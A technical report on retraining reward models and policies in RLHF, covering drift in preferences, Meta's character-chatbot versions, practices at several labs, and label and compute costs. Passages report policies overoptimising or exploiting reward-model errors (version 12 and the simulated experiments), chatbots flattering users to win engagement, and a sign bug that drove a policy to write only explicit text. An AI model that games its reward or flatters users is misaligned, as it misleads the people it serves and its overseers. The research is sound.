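A reward model can be accurate on data like its training data and much less accurate on data from other sources. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one public set of comparisons, using labels produced by a weaker model, and tested them on other sets meant to capture the same broad quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness. With the simplest training method, models tested on their own dataset averaged 1.0 percentage point below a ceiling set by training on the original labels. On the other datasets, they averaged 6.4 points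 below it. The weak labels accounted for only 1.2 of those 6.4 points, so most of the loss would have remained with the original labels. The datasets differ in prompts, writing style and labelling rules at once, so the experiment does not show which difference caused the loss.

The *RMGAP* (2026) benchmark varies what the user asks for. Each item has four responses in different styles and a prompt written to suit each one, so the best response to one prompt is the wrong choice for another. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model in the published RewardBench 2 results, got 68% of pairs right, where guessing would get 50%. A reward model that applies one general standard to every prompt will do badly on this kind of test, and it would have the same trouble if a developer changed the instructions.

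People also change their minds. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked over 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. On average, people changed their answers to the six repeated comparisons 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. For people with unstable answers, models fitted to earlier sessions became less accurate over time.

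Some participants seemed to simplify their reasoning and consider fewer facts about each patient, while others seemed to vary at random. A developer would want the reward model to reflect a considered change of mind but not the effects of tiredness, and a stored choice doesn't show which of the two caused it. Two weeks of kidney decisions also give little evidence of how fast people's taste in chatbot replies changes.

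### Fifteen versions of a Meta chatbot

The most detailed evidence from a product in use comes from Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a chatbot that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, seven from before its public launch in July 2024 and eight from after. In each cycle, Meta gathered conversations, asked annotators which replies were more engaging, trained reward models on the accumulated data and trained a new version of the chatbot.

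The target was user engagement, which Meta measured as breadth (how regularly people used the chatbot during a test week) and depth (how much they used it if they used it at all). Engagement is not the same as user benefit, since someone may talk to a character more because it is good company or because it flatters them. Nie and colleagues found that users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. Partly for that reason, they decided against training the chatbot directly on such signals.

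Nie and colleagues tested four successive reward models on four batches of comparisons from late 2024. In static chats, annotators judged replies in existing conversations. In interactive chats, they talked to the character and compared two replies at each turn. Each cell shows the percentage accuracy on static chats, then on interactive chats.

| Newest data in training | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
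|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 / 60.8 | 57.2 / 50.3 | 55.8 / 50.0 | 57.5 / 51.3 |
| October | 71.5 / 63.4 | 72.1 / 64.4 | 55.7 / 51.0 | 55.5 / 52.1 |
| November | 73.2 / 64.5 | 74.3 / 62.4 | 72.5 / 62.8 | 61.9 / 54.6 |
| December | 74.2 / 64.4 | 73.5 / 63.1 | 75.4 / 64.8 | 74.2 / 66.9 |

The reward models mostly scored 55% to 60% on static chats and 50% to 55% on interactive ones when tested on batches newer than their training data. Guessing would score 50%. Adding a batch to the training data raised accuracy on that batch by 12 to 17 points for static chats and 12 to 14 points for interactive ones.

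There was no sign of forgetting, since accuracy on the September batch was slightly higher in December than at the start. But each model trained on all the data up to its date, so the result doesn't show that a reward model could learn safely from new comparisons alone. Nie and colleagues credit their consistent labelling guidelines for how well old and new batches worked together.

The September model was about as accurate on the December batch as on the October one, whereas gradual ageing would have made it less accurate each month. Nie and colleagues suggest that each batch has its own patterns of preference. The chatbot, its features and its users' prompts could all change between batches, so these figures do not measure how much of the lost accuracy came from changes in the policy.

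Meta separately tested the effect of the prompts used to train the policy. It trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from the latest version's conversations and one on prompts from earlier versions. The copy trained on recent prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth.

### Version 12

Before release, Meta checked how often its reward model scored a new version's reply above the previous version's. Until the launch, these win rates were 54% to 58%, while human judges preferred the new version only 50% to 53% of the time. Even an excellent reward model would show some of this gap, because noise in human choices pulls win rates towards 50%.

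Version 12 of Meta's chatbot, from November 2024, had a reward-model win rate of 70.7% on user traffic but only 43.7% on internal traffic. In a test on real users, depth fell by 2.9%, with a margin of error of 2.7 points, and breadth hardly changed. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the chatbot towards replies on which the reward model was unreliable. Gao and colleagues' curves show the same pattern with a simulated rater instead of real users.

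Meta then capped the reward-model win rate at 65%, with 60% as the ideal, and began treating a large gap between user and internal traffic as a warning.

| Version | Win rate, user traffic (%) | Win rate, internal traffic (%) | Change in breadth (%) | Change in depth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 66.5 | 63.7 | +4.5 | +18.2 |
| 12 | 70.7 | 43.7 | +0.05 | −2.9 |
| 13 | 58.8 | 57.3 | +2.1 | +19.4 |
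| 14 | 68.1 | 57.3 | +8.8 | +11.2 |
| 15 | 55.7 | 50.3 | +0.4 | +5.0 |

Nie and colleagues describe versions 13 to 15 as keeping to these limits, but version 14 reached 68.1% on user traffic and engagement still rose strongly. Version 11 was also above 65% and did well. The gap between the two win rates separates version 12 from these two more clearly. It was 27 points for version 12, 11 for version 14 and 3 for version 11. With only one failed release to learn from, neither warning sign has a well-established threshold.

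## How do developers retrain on collected feedback?

Developers usually keep a reward model current through periodic RLHF, and the results depend on what each round carries over from the ones before.

### One round, step by step

Let π₀ be the initial policy, usually a language model already trained to imitate good answers. Round k, starting with k = 1, runs as follows.

1. Draw a set of prompts and have the latest policy, πₖ₋₁, write two outputs for each.
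2. Ask people which output in each pair they prefer, and store their answers as a new batch, Dₖ.
3. Build a training set from the batches D₁ to Dₖ.
4. Choose starting parameters for the reward model and fit it to the training set by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss.
5. Choose the reward for the policy, which can be the new reward model's score alone or a combination with earlier models' scores.
6. Choose a starting policy and train it against that reward, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. The result is πₖ.
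7. Test πₖ, then either stop or begin round k + 1.

The baseline of Asghari and colleagues uses every batch in step 3 and restarts both models. Other versions differ in steps 3 to 6.

In step 3, training on only the newest batch takes little compute, and the data resemble the policy's current outputs. Training on everything gives the reward model more to learn from. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) tested a mixture of older and newer pairs. The original reward model labeled the older pairs, and the newer pairs compared the updated policy's outputs with those of the previous policy. The mixture led to a better policy than either kind of pair did alone, though the test used no human labels.

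In step 4, developers can start the reward model from a pretrained language model or from the previous round's reward model. Starting from the previous one saves computation, but if they then use all the stored data, the model trains on the oldest comparisons again in every round. After five rounds it has made five passes over the first batch, whereas many developers stop at one pass to avoid memorisation. Using only new comparisons avoids the repetition, but the model may forget what it learned from the old ones.

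Developers also choose which policy to start from in step 6. Continuing from the latest policy keeps what it has learned, including any unwanted behavior, while going back to the initial policy discards all of that. Developers can instead blend the parameters of several policies. *TPMM-DPO* (2026), a method for repeated rounds of DPO, merges the current policy with earlier ones using learned weights and uses the merged model as the reference policy for the next round.

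### From continuous collection to batches

The first large experiment with language models ran almost continuously. In each of their 19 refits during policy training, Ziegler and colleagues made a single pass over all the labels so far. Before the policy's nth training episode, the system needed

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) × [1 − (1 − n/E)²]

labels, where N₀ is the number collected before policy training, N is the final total and E is the number of episodes, two million. By the halfway point it had three quarters of the labels it would add during training. The reward model therefore got most of its data while the policy still had a lot of training ahead. If the labellers fell behind this schedule, policy training paused.

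Collecting labels continuously during training helped with summarization but not with continuing a passage in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. On those two style tasks, with 5,000 labels, the policy trained on continuously collected labels won 50% and 52% of comparisons against one whose labels all came from the original model's outputs. On summarization, with 60,000 labels, it won 64% for Reddit posts and 65% for news articles, though the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit.

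Even the gain on summaries is uncertain, because repeating training runs with human labellers was expensive and results varied a lot between runs. The Reddit policy trained on 60,000 labels won 40% of comparisons against one trained on 30,000. Doubling the labels is unlikely to have made the policy worse, so these figures can probably vary by ten points or more by chance.

The system was also hard to run. Labelling, reward-model fitting and policy training all depended on each other, so a bug in one stopped everything. To debug one part, the researchers often had to switch to offline training and back. Workers had to return labels quickly, which left little time to check them. By the time the labelling company identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have been trained on some of that person's answers.

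A bug in Ziegler and colleagues' code reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty for moving away from the original model. Labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy learned to write only that, in fluent English. The researchers were asleep while this happened, and they suggested that any labeller should be able to halt a training run.

Some researchers concluded that developers should collect labels in batches and freeze the reward model while the policy trains. This gives developers as much time as they need for quality control and lets them work on one component at a time. The researchers also expected human data to stay scarce enough that refitting the reward model from scratch would remain practical.

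Stiennon and colleagues adopted this approach the following year. They trained four generations of reward models on about 10,800, 41,900, 47,100 and 64,700 labels, with each set containing the one before. Their process was less orderly than the algorithm above, because they had no systematic plan for which policies to sample from and chose what seemed best at the time. Fewer than a quarter of the final labels involved a summary from a policy trained with reinforcement learning. Most of the rest compared summaries from imitation-trained models, best-of-N selections and human-written references.

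To check whether the labellers' standards were changing, most batches also included comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from the same imitation-trained model. A shift in how often labellers preferred the model's summaries would suggest that their standards had changed. The rate stayed roughly constant, which made it safer to pool old and new labels.

### Fresh comparisons or just more of them?

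A policy trained over several rounds has usually been trained on more data than one trained in a single round, so an improvement may come from the amount of data, and extra old comparisons might have helped as much as the new ones. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested this at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

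Anthropic collected comparisons in three stages. The first used the initial 52-billion-parameter model and produced 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. The second used best-of-N sampling, usually with 16 answers, and added 52,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 2,000 for harmlessness. In the third, policies trained with RLHF produced the answers, and Anthropic retrained these policies roughly weekly for about five weeks. This stage added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons.

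Bai and colleagues called the third stage "iterated online" training, but each round trained new reward models and new policies on a mix of old and new data. Because RLHF makes a policy's outputs less varied, they gave crowdworkers several policies at once, taken from different rounds and points in training.

Crowdworkers preferred the resulting model to one trained on the first two stages alone. But it also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled test. They trained one reward model on the 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from the first stage and another on an equally large set with about 15,000 from each stage. They then trained a policy against each reward model with identical settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy based on the mixed set.

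This is good evidence that comparisons on better outputs are more useful than the same number on the initial model's outputs. It is weaker evidence for weekly retraining, since a third of the mixed set came from best-of-N sampling, which needs no new policy. The group of crowdworkers also changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues suspect that its quality improved, which would favour the later data.

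Better outputs were harder to judge. The final reward model predicted 74% of held-out choices from the first stage, 70% from the second and 67% from the third.

### Fourteen weekly batches at Meta

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes the same approach on a much larger scale. Meta collected 14 weekly batches of comparisons for its chatbot, Llama 2-Chat. The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first week to 249,356 in the last as Meta added annotators and they became faster. Of the 1.4 million comparisons in total, 45% came in the last three weeks. Over this period Meta trained five successive versions of the chatbot with RLHF, rather than one every week.

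Before each new version, Meta gathered comparisons on answers from its latest chatbot. It also had the new and previous versions answer the same prompts during the next round of labelling. This let Meta check for regressions at no extra cost, because the answers were also used as training data.

Llama 2 had two reward models, each trained on a different mix of data. The helpfulness model trained on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, plus an equal share drawn from its safety comparisons and public datasets. The safety model used 90% safety data and 10% helpfulness data, and the helpfulness data made it more accurate on pairs where both answers were safe. Meta first used the public data, about 1.5 million comparisons, as a temporary substitute while it collected its own. It kept the public data because it saw no harm from doing so and thought the data might make the reward models harder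 to exploit.

Until version 4, Meta trained the Llama 2 policy by having it write many answers per prompt and then imitate those that the reward model scored highest. Version 3 became worse at writing rhyming poems because it learned only from version 2's answers. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data. *Llama 2* reports that this fixed the problem but gives no figures.

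As the chatbot improved, annotators found it harder to choose between its answers and rated a much larger share of pairs as nearly equal. The helpfulness reward model predicted 81% of their choices when they thought one answer was significantly better, but only 55% when they considered the difference negligible.

### Llama 3 and more recent accounts

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports six rounds of training. In each round, the reward model trained on all the comparisons available at the time, while the policy trained with DPO, mainly on the newest batches, so that its training data resembled its current outputs. Both used only pairs in which annotators rated one answer better or significantly better than the other, which excluded near-ties.

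Meta raised the difficulty of the prompts as the model improved, to target its weaknesses. Flaws could carry over from one round to the next, because earlier versions of the model wrote much of the training data. The data from early rounds had too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies, so Meta wrote rules to remove or rebalance such examples.

| Project | Comparisons | What the reward model trained on | Where each new policy started |
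|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Up to 60,000 per task | All labels so far | The policy continued without a restart |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 64,700 | All labels so far | A model trained to imitate human summaries |
| Bai and colleagues | 162,000 | A mix of old and new | The initial policy |
| *Llama 2* | 1.4 million, plus 1.5 million public ones | Meta's own labels, mixed with public ones | The base model |
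| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Shares by topic, no total | All comparisons so far, without near-ties | Apparently a pretrained model, fine-tuned again |

All five projects trained a new reward model each time they retrained, instead of continuing to train the previous one. Four of them also appear to have restarted policy training.

Of the more recent developer accounts, Nie and colleagues' report on Meta's character chatbot describes successive rounds in the most detail. Cohere's 2025 report gives the size of each stage of reward-model training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in production as a continuing process in which developers keep revising the data and reward models, without naming a developer or giving a schedule. *RLHF Workflow* had already noted in 2024 that the data and training details behind the Claude and Llama 2 results were not fully open.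 These accounts don't establish how often developers retrain the newest general-purpose chatbots, or how many human comparisons they use.

### A simulated test of the choices

Developers rarely test one retraining choice at a time, because training each version costs too much. Wolf and colleagues ran such tests with small models and a simulated rater. Their prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a public set of 52,000 instructions. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the human labellers, and its score was treated as the true reward. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models trained on the simulated preferences had 70 million or 160 million.

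In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the simulated rater chose between them. Wolf and colleagues trained a new reward model on these choices for five epochs, always starting from the same base model, and then trained the policy with PPO for 6,000 steps. They measured the true reward every 300 steps on 2,000 unseen instructions and repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

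| Choice | Options | Result by the fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | All batches; the newest batch; an equal sample from each batch, with the total held constant | All batches did best; the sample was slightly better than the newest batch |
| Reward | The newest model's score; the average or the lowest of all the models' scores; one model with averaged parameters | Little difference with small reward models; more benefit from combining larger ones |
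| Starting policy | The initial policy; the latest policy; a blend | The initial policy was the most reliable and the latest policy the worst |

In the first round, the policy overoptimised so badly that its average true reward fell below zero on the simulated rater's scale once its KL divergence from the initial policy passed about 200. By the fourth round, all three ways of choosing comparisons kept the true reward positive even at high KL, provided that the policy restarted from its initial version each time.

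Training on all batches had its clearest advantage at KLs between 50 and 200. Most of this advantage probably came from the amount of data. By the fourth round, the full set held 4,000 comparisons, while the sample and the newest batch held 1,000 each. The sample had the same mix of old and new comparisons as the full set but did only slightly better than the newest batch. A developer who collects hundreds of thousands of comparisons per round may therefore gain less from keeping the old ones, since each additional comparison helps less as the total grows.

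Combining reward models was a poor substitute for combining data when the models had 70 million parameters. With 160 million, using the average or the lowest of all the models' scores came close to the results of training on every batch, but this requires running every earlier reward model throughout policy training. Averaging the models' parameters instead leaves only one model to run.

The gap between the reward model's score and the true reward narrowed with each round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth regardless of the choices made. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of the two rewards and found a problem that average scores partly missed: the distributions moved apart again at high KL in every round. *Fake it till You Make it* (2025) reports a similar levelling-off in image generation, where a reward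 model retrained on the latest generator's images improved each round, but only marginally after several.

### Mistakes that carry over

The starting policy mattered most when an early round went wrong. Wolf and colleagues set the starting parameters for round k with

startₖ = (1 − η) × startₖ₋₁ + η × πₖ₋₁

where πₖ₋₁ stands for the parameters of the last trained policy and η lies between 0 and 1. With η at 0, every round begins from the initial policy. With η at 1, each round continues from the latest one, and values in between give a blend.

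Policies that continued from the latest version overoptimised in the first two rounds, and their average true reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Policies that trained on the same kind of sampled data but restarted each time improved in every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety, since a policy trained for a long time writes much the same answer each time and has few alternatives to learn from. The penalty for moving away gave little protection because it measured distance from the policy at the start of the current round, so it did not pull a damaged policy back towards the initial one.

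Blended policies improved steadily on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover. Larger reward models made blending work better, and Wolf and colleagues think blending might match restarting after more rounds. Restarting limits how far the policy can improve, because in every round it must relearn what the last policy could already do.

Continuing from the latest policy might work if developers stopped training before the policy overoptimised. In these experiments, every policy trained for the full 6,000 steps, even if its true reward was falling. A developer with good human evaluations could instead return to an earlier checkpoint, but these fixed-length simulations did not test that option.

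More rounds also don't guarantee a stable reward model, meaning one that stays the same when it is refit after a policy trains against it and people compare the policy's new outputs. Wolf and colleagues point to a theorem that guarantees steady convergence to such a model under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's outputs. PPO generally violates this condition, because a slight change in scores can make a very different kind of answer score highest.

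## What does retraining cost in labels, computation and time?

Each round of retraining needs new comparisons, a new reward model and a newly trained policy. Human comparisons cost from about $1 to more than $10 each, and with only a few rounds they can cost more than the computing. Computing becomes the larger cost when refitting is frequent, because every fit processes all the stored data again. Published durations suggest that a comparison takes roughly two to eight weeks to affect a deployed chatbot.

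### What a comparison costs

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook last revised in September 2026, puts the price of a human comparison at $1 or more, and sometimes above $10. The offline baseline of Asghari and colleagues used 200,000 comparisons from a simulated rater. At $1 to $10 each, the same number of human comparisons would have cost $200,000 to $2 million, and a single round of 25,600 would have cost $25,600 to $256,000.

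Reading time accounts for much of the price of a comparison. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot whose answers were about 290 tokens long, or roughly 215 words. At 240 words a minute, a labeller needs almost two minutes to read a pair of these answers, without checking any facts. 200,000 comparisons would take about 6,000 hours, or three people working full time for a year, and a price of $1 per comparison would amount to about $33 per hour of reading. Video clips are much quicker to judge. Christiano and colleagues needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time for each task.

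Developers usually buy comparisons in bulk. According to Lambert, a small contract costs around $500,000 and delivers weekly batches for six weeks. At $1 to $10 each, that buys 50,000 to 500,000 comparisons. Buyers discard some of these, especially from the early batches, which serve partly to calibrate the instructions. If a buyer discards a fifth of the labels, each usable one costs a quarter more.

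In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, the blogger ddkang estimated that labelling cost about 3.1 times as much as the marginal computing for training the top models released in 2024. That estimate covers all kinds of labelled data, not only comparisons. It also depends heavily on what counts as computing, because working out a post-training recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the computation of the final few runs, according to Lambert.

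### Paying for agreement

Labellers disagree, so developers spend money on training and checking them. Stiennon and colleagues gave their labellers detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and sent regular feedback. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%, ±4 points). More training could hardly have raised the labellers' agreement with the researchers, because the researchers disagreed among themselves.

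Another option is to have several annotators label each pair. Nie and colleagues tested this for Meta's character chatbot, with three annotators per pair. They trained reward models on different selections of these labels, then tested the models on single labels and on pairs where all three annotators had agreed.

| Labels used for training | Accuracy on single labels (%) | Accuracy on unanimous pairs (%) |
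|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0 | 66.8 |
| One per pair, picked at random | 60.2 | 71.0 |
| All three per pair | 58.9 | 70.6 |
| Only the unanimous pairs | 59.0 | 70.9 |

For training, one label per pair worked as well as three, at a third of the price. The model trained on one label per pair improved by 4.1 points when tested on unanimous pairs, but by only 1.2 points when tested on single labels, where noise hid most of the gain. A developer with a limited budget should therefore collect the extra labels for the test set. Nie and colleagues caution that engagement is a matter of taste, and that factual tasks may need stricter agreement in training too.

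Testing the policy also takes labels, and it takes many when a new version is only slightly better than the last, as Meta's versions were before launch. Measuring a win rate to within 3 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 1,100 comparisons, and each round needs a new set because the policy has changed.

### Labels that lose value

Experiments at Anthropic and Meta suggest that a comparison becomes less useful once the policy stops producing the kind of output that was compared. Buying comparisons in bulk makes this harder to avoid. According to Lambert, labelling companies plan their workforces weeks or months ahead, and buyers have to book work in popular subjects such as mathematics and coding weeks in advance. If policy training falls behind, the developer often can't postpone the labelling, so people keep comparing outputs from a policy that is about to be replaced. Lambert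 describes inexperienced teams that reach the last weeks of a contract still collecting comparisons on models they have little confidence in. He thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that were never used to train a final model.

### The computing bill

Suppose a project collects T batches of comparisons and refits the reward model after every τ batches, each time on everything collected so far. The first fit processes τ batches, the second 2τ, and so on up to T. If T is a multiple of τ, the total is

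τ + 2τ + … + T = T(T/τ + 1) / 2

The 200,000 comparisons of Asghari and colleagues make 3,125 batches of 64. The table shows how many batches the reward model would process under different schedules. These totals are calculated, not measured, and assume one pass over the data per fit. When τ doesn't divide 3,125 evenly, the last fit comes after a shorter interval, so the exact total differs slightly from the formula.

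| Batches between fits | Number of fits | Batches processed | Relative to a single fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,125 | 1 | 3,125 | 1 |
| 400 | 8 | 14,325 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 32 | 52,725 | 17 |
| 25 | 125 | 196,875 | 63 |
| 1 | 3,125 | 4,884,375 | 1,563 |

Asghari and colleagues, who used the 400-batch schedule, note that shorter periods give better policies but become "computationally onerous".

With refits every 400 batches, doubling the number of comparisons would also multiply the total processing by 3.8. A developer can limit this growth by waiting longer between later fits. Fitting after 400, 800, 1,600 and 3,125 batches processes 5,925 batches in total, 1.9 times as many as a single fit, but the reward model fitted after 1,600 batches is then used for nearly half the project. Stiennon and colleagues' four generations of reward models had irregular gaps, and their training sets add up to about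 2.5 times the size of the final one.

Retraining the policy takes additional computation. Asghari and colleagues restarted the policy each round too, so the computation needed to train it rises by the same factor of 4.6. At two answers per prompt, the policy generates about 1.8 million answers during training instead of 400,000.

The researchers also saved a checkpoint every 160 batches and kept the one with the best win rate on 1,000 test prompts. Testing the roughly 90 checkpoints from eight rounds takes about 90,000 judgments, nearly half the number of training comparisons. A simulated rater can make these judgments cheaply, but human judges would charge at least $90,000.

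For a larger model, Lambert reproduces training figures for Olmo 3, an open 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its DPO stage, which trained directly on comparisons, took about 18 hours for a full sweep of learning rates, with 64 GPUs per job. Each job therefore used at most 1,152 GPU-hours, or about $2,300 at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. The developers later extended the model's reinforcement learning by 21 days on 224 GPUs, which would cost about $226,000 at the same price. That extension used checkable answers instead of human preferences, but it shows how much the cost of retraining depends on the method of policy training. At $1 per human comparison, a DPO job costs far less than a round of 25,600 comparisons, while the reinforcement learning extension costs as much as about 226,000.

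### From a label to a deployed policy

A labeller may choose between two answers in a couple of minutes, but the choice has to pass through several stages before it can change what users see. The durations below come from different projects, so their sum is only a rough guide.

| Stage | Reported duration | Project |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next reward model | Up to 25 to 41 days | Meta's character chatbot |
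| Training the policy | About 5 days of reinforcement learning | Olmo 3 |
| Evaluating and merging checkpoints | About 12 hours | Olmo 3, after an earlier training stage |
| Testing on users | 7 days | Meta's character chatbot |

The first row comes from the dates of the newest data in the four reward models that Nie and colleagues compared: 23 September, 18 October, 18 November and 29 December 2024. If there were no other reward models in between, a comparison that just missed the November cut-off went unused for 41 days. Its effect would have reached users after about 53 days, compared with about 13 for a comparison that arrived just before a cut-off.

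Neither figure includes quality checks or fitting the reward model. A version that fails its test adds another cycle, and Meta released a new version only about every five weeks after launch. Technical problems also often delay the computation. For example, the five days for Olmo 3 include at least one day lost to instability.

Until a new reward model replaces the old one, the chatbot in use stays the same, while the policy in training keeps learning from the old model's scores. If a labeller rejects an answer that the old model overrates, training continues to reward similar answers during this period. A developer can avoid this by pausing policy training, but then the policy doesn't improve.

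In periodic RLHF, the delay also affects data collection. In one of Asghari and colleagues' rounds, all 25,600 comparisons were between outputs from the same policy, even though the early comparisons could already have been used to improve it.

### Overlapping generation and training

Policy training also involves delays, because the policy must generate a set of answers and the reward model must score them before each update can begin. If separate GPUs handle generation and updating, each group sits idle while the other works. Noukhovitch and colleagues ran both at once, so each update used answers the policy had generated one step earlier.

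For the 8-billion-parameter chatbot, writing a set of answers took 21 seconds and updating the model took 33, so a step took 54 seconds when one followed the other. Perfect overlap would have cut this to 33 seconds. Running both at once actually took 39, probably because the two processes interfered with each other and had to exchange answers and model parameters. Over 233 steps, overlapping cut the time by 28%, from about 210 minutes to 151. The main results give a larger saving of 38%, from 230 minutes to 142, but the step timings fit an appendix table that lists 213 and 154. With or without overlap, training produced a chatbot whose answers GPT-4o preferred to human-written ones 57.2% of the time.

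When generation and training overlap, the policy learns from slightly old answers. Noukhovitch and colleagues tested the effect by having small summarising policies write up to 64 batches of answers before training on them one by one. With 64 batches, the last update used answers from 63 updates earlier. A large reward model supplied the true preferences. Waiting for two batches instead of one made little difference, but the win rate fell as the number of batches grew. With PPO, old answers slowed the policy's progress along the trade-off between win rate and distance from the initial policy, but did not worsen the trade-off itself.

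Online DPO worked best with old answers. In this method, the reward model ranks two of the policy's own answers and the policy trains on the pair. Larger policies also coped better with old answers. Training was faster still when the policy wrote four answers per prompt and trained only on the best and the worst. A 2.8-billion-parameter policy then reached the same win rate 2.5 times as fast as with ordinary training, but it moved further from its starting point. Gao and colleagues' curves suggest that moving further raises the risk of overoptimisation.

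Later systems correct for the age of the answers. The usual correction, as *COPC* (2026) sets it out, weights each token by

w = π(token) / μ(token)

where π is the current policy's probability for the token and μ is that of the older policy that wrote it. Training clips the weight so that no token counts for too much. *LlamaRL* (2025), a training system for large models, reports that with corrections of this kind the harm from old answers was negligible.

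Corrections can fail when the answers are very old. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a few answers can then receive enormous weights and dominate the update. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each answer. If 100 answers have equal weights, it is 100. If one answer has a weight of 100 and the other 99 have weights of 1, it is about 4, so most of the answers contribute almost nothing. Huang and colleagues reduced the learning rate when the effective sample size fell, which kept training stable on answers up to 128 steps old. Their tests used maths and general reasoning, where old answers still have reliable scores.

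Faster policy training doesn't get human comparisons into the reward model any sooner. Noukhovitch and colleagues used a fixed reward model, and their method saved about an hour, which is a large share of a short training run but a tiny part of a process that takes weeks. A policy that trains faster against an old reward model also starts to exploit the reward model's errors sooner.

### When more frequent retraining pays

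More frequent retraining pays when the labels it saves are worth more than the computation it adds:

p × (N_rare − N_often) > C_often − C_rare

Here p is the price of one comparison. N_rare and N_often are the numbers of comparisons needed to reach the same quality with rare and frequent retraining, and C_rare and C_often are the corresponding computing costs.

Suppose a comparison costs $1 and processing one batch, including training the policy on it, also costs $1. Refitting every 400 batches instead of once adds 11,200 batches, so to break even it has to save 11,200 of the 200,000 comparisons, or 5.6%. If a comparison costs $10 instead, saving 0.56% is enough. Refitting after every batch adds about 4.9 million batches. At $1 per comparison, no saving could cover that, because the added batches cost more than all 200,000 comparisons.

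The $1 for computing is an assumption. A step in Noukhovitch and colleagues' chatbot experiment took 54 seconds on eight GPUs, which costs about $0.24 at $2 per GPU-hour, and a much larger model would cost more. The result for refitting after every batch also depends on each refit going through all the old data. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* proposes updates that need the same amount of computation however many comparisons have accumulated, which would remove most of the added computing cost of updating the reward model often.

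The inequality leaves out two things that favour frequent retraining. First, a developer may never reach the target quality using only comparisons of the initial policy's outputs, however many it buys. Then N_rare is infinite, and some retraining is necessary at any price. Second, a developer may value getting a better chatbot a month earlier, which would add another term to the left-hand side.

### Labels from an AI judge

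Lambert puts the price of comparisons made by an AI model below $0.01 per label, at least a hundred times cheaper than a person, so 200,000 labels would cost under $2,000. Using an AI model also requires no contract or booked workforce, and the model can label a new policy's outputs the same day.

Labelling can still be the largest expense in a project that relies heavily on AI judges. In *Direct Nash Optimization*, Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) planned a run with 600,000 training inputs at Microsoft Research. Each round of GPT-4 labelling cost about $34,000, generating the answers cost $6,000, and training took another 12 to 24 hours. Those were 2024 prices, and AI labels have been getting cheaper, while human labour has not.

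Cheap labels weaken the financial case for frequent retraining. At $0.01 per label, the 11,200 extra batches in the example would have to save 1.12 million labels to cover their cost, more than five times the number in the whole project. Retraining rarely and buying more labels would be cheaper, as long as the reward model could still learn enough from labels on old outputs. Where it can't, AI labels make it affordable to label every new policy's outputs.

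The main drawback of AI labels is bias. Lambert's rule of thumb is that AI comparisons are less noisy than human ones but more biased, and collecting more labels doesn't correct bias. Suppose people prefer one style of answer to another 60% of the time, and an AI judge's labels give a figure of 65%. An estimate from 100 human labels has a typical error of 4.9 points, about the same as the judge's 5-point error, which remains however many labels the judge produces. AI judges also tend to prefer their own answers to those of other models, which is a problem when the policy and the judge come from the same model.

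Lambert recommends that beginners try AI labels first, but he expects larger projects to add human ones eventually. Some researchers combine the two by sending difficult comparisons to people and the rest to an AI judge. If people labelled a tenth of 200,000 comparisons at $1 each, the total, including the AI labels, would be about $22,000, compared with $200,000 for human labels alone. Choosing which comparisons to send to people is the hard part, because a biased judge can give confident and consistent labels to the pairs it gets wrong.

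## Can a reward model be updated without starting again?

A reward model can learn from new comparisons without being refitted to all the old ones. If the developer trains only its scalar head, there is a theoretical limit on how much accuracy this can lose. There is no such guarantee when the whole network is trained, so developers need another way to prevent forgetting, often by keeping the old comparisons.

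### Small steps on each new batch

The simplest approach is to keep training the existing model. When a batch arrives, the developer takes one or a few gradient steps on its Bradley–Terry loss. The compute needed for an update doesn't grow with the number of earlier comparisons. In the example with 3,125 batches, updating this way processes 3,125 batches in total, compared with almost 4.9 million when refitting on all the data so far each time.

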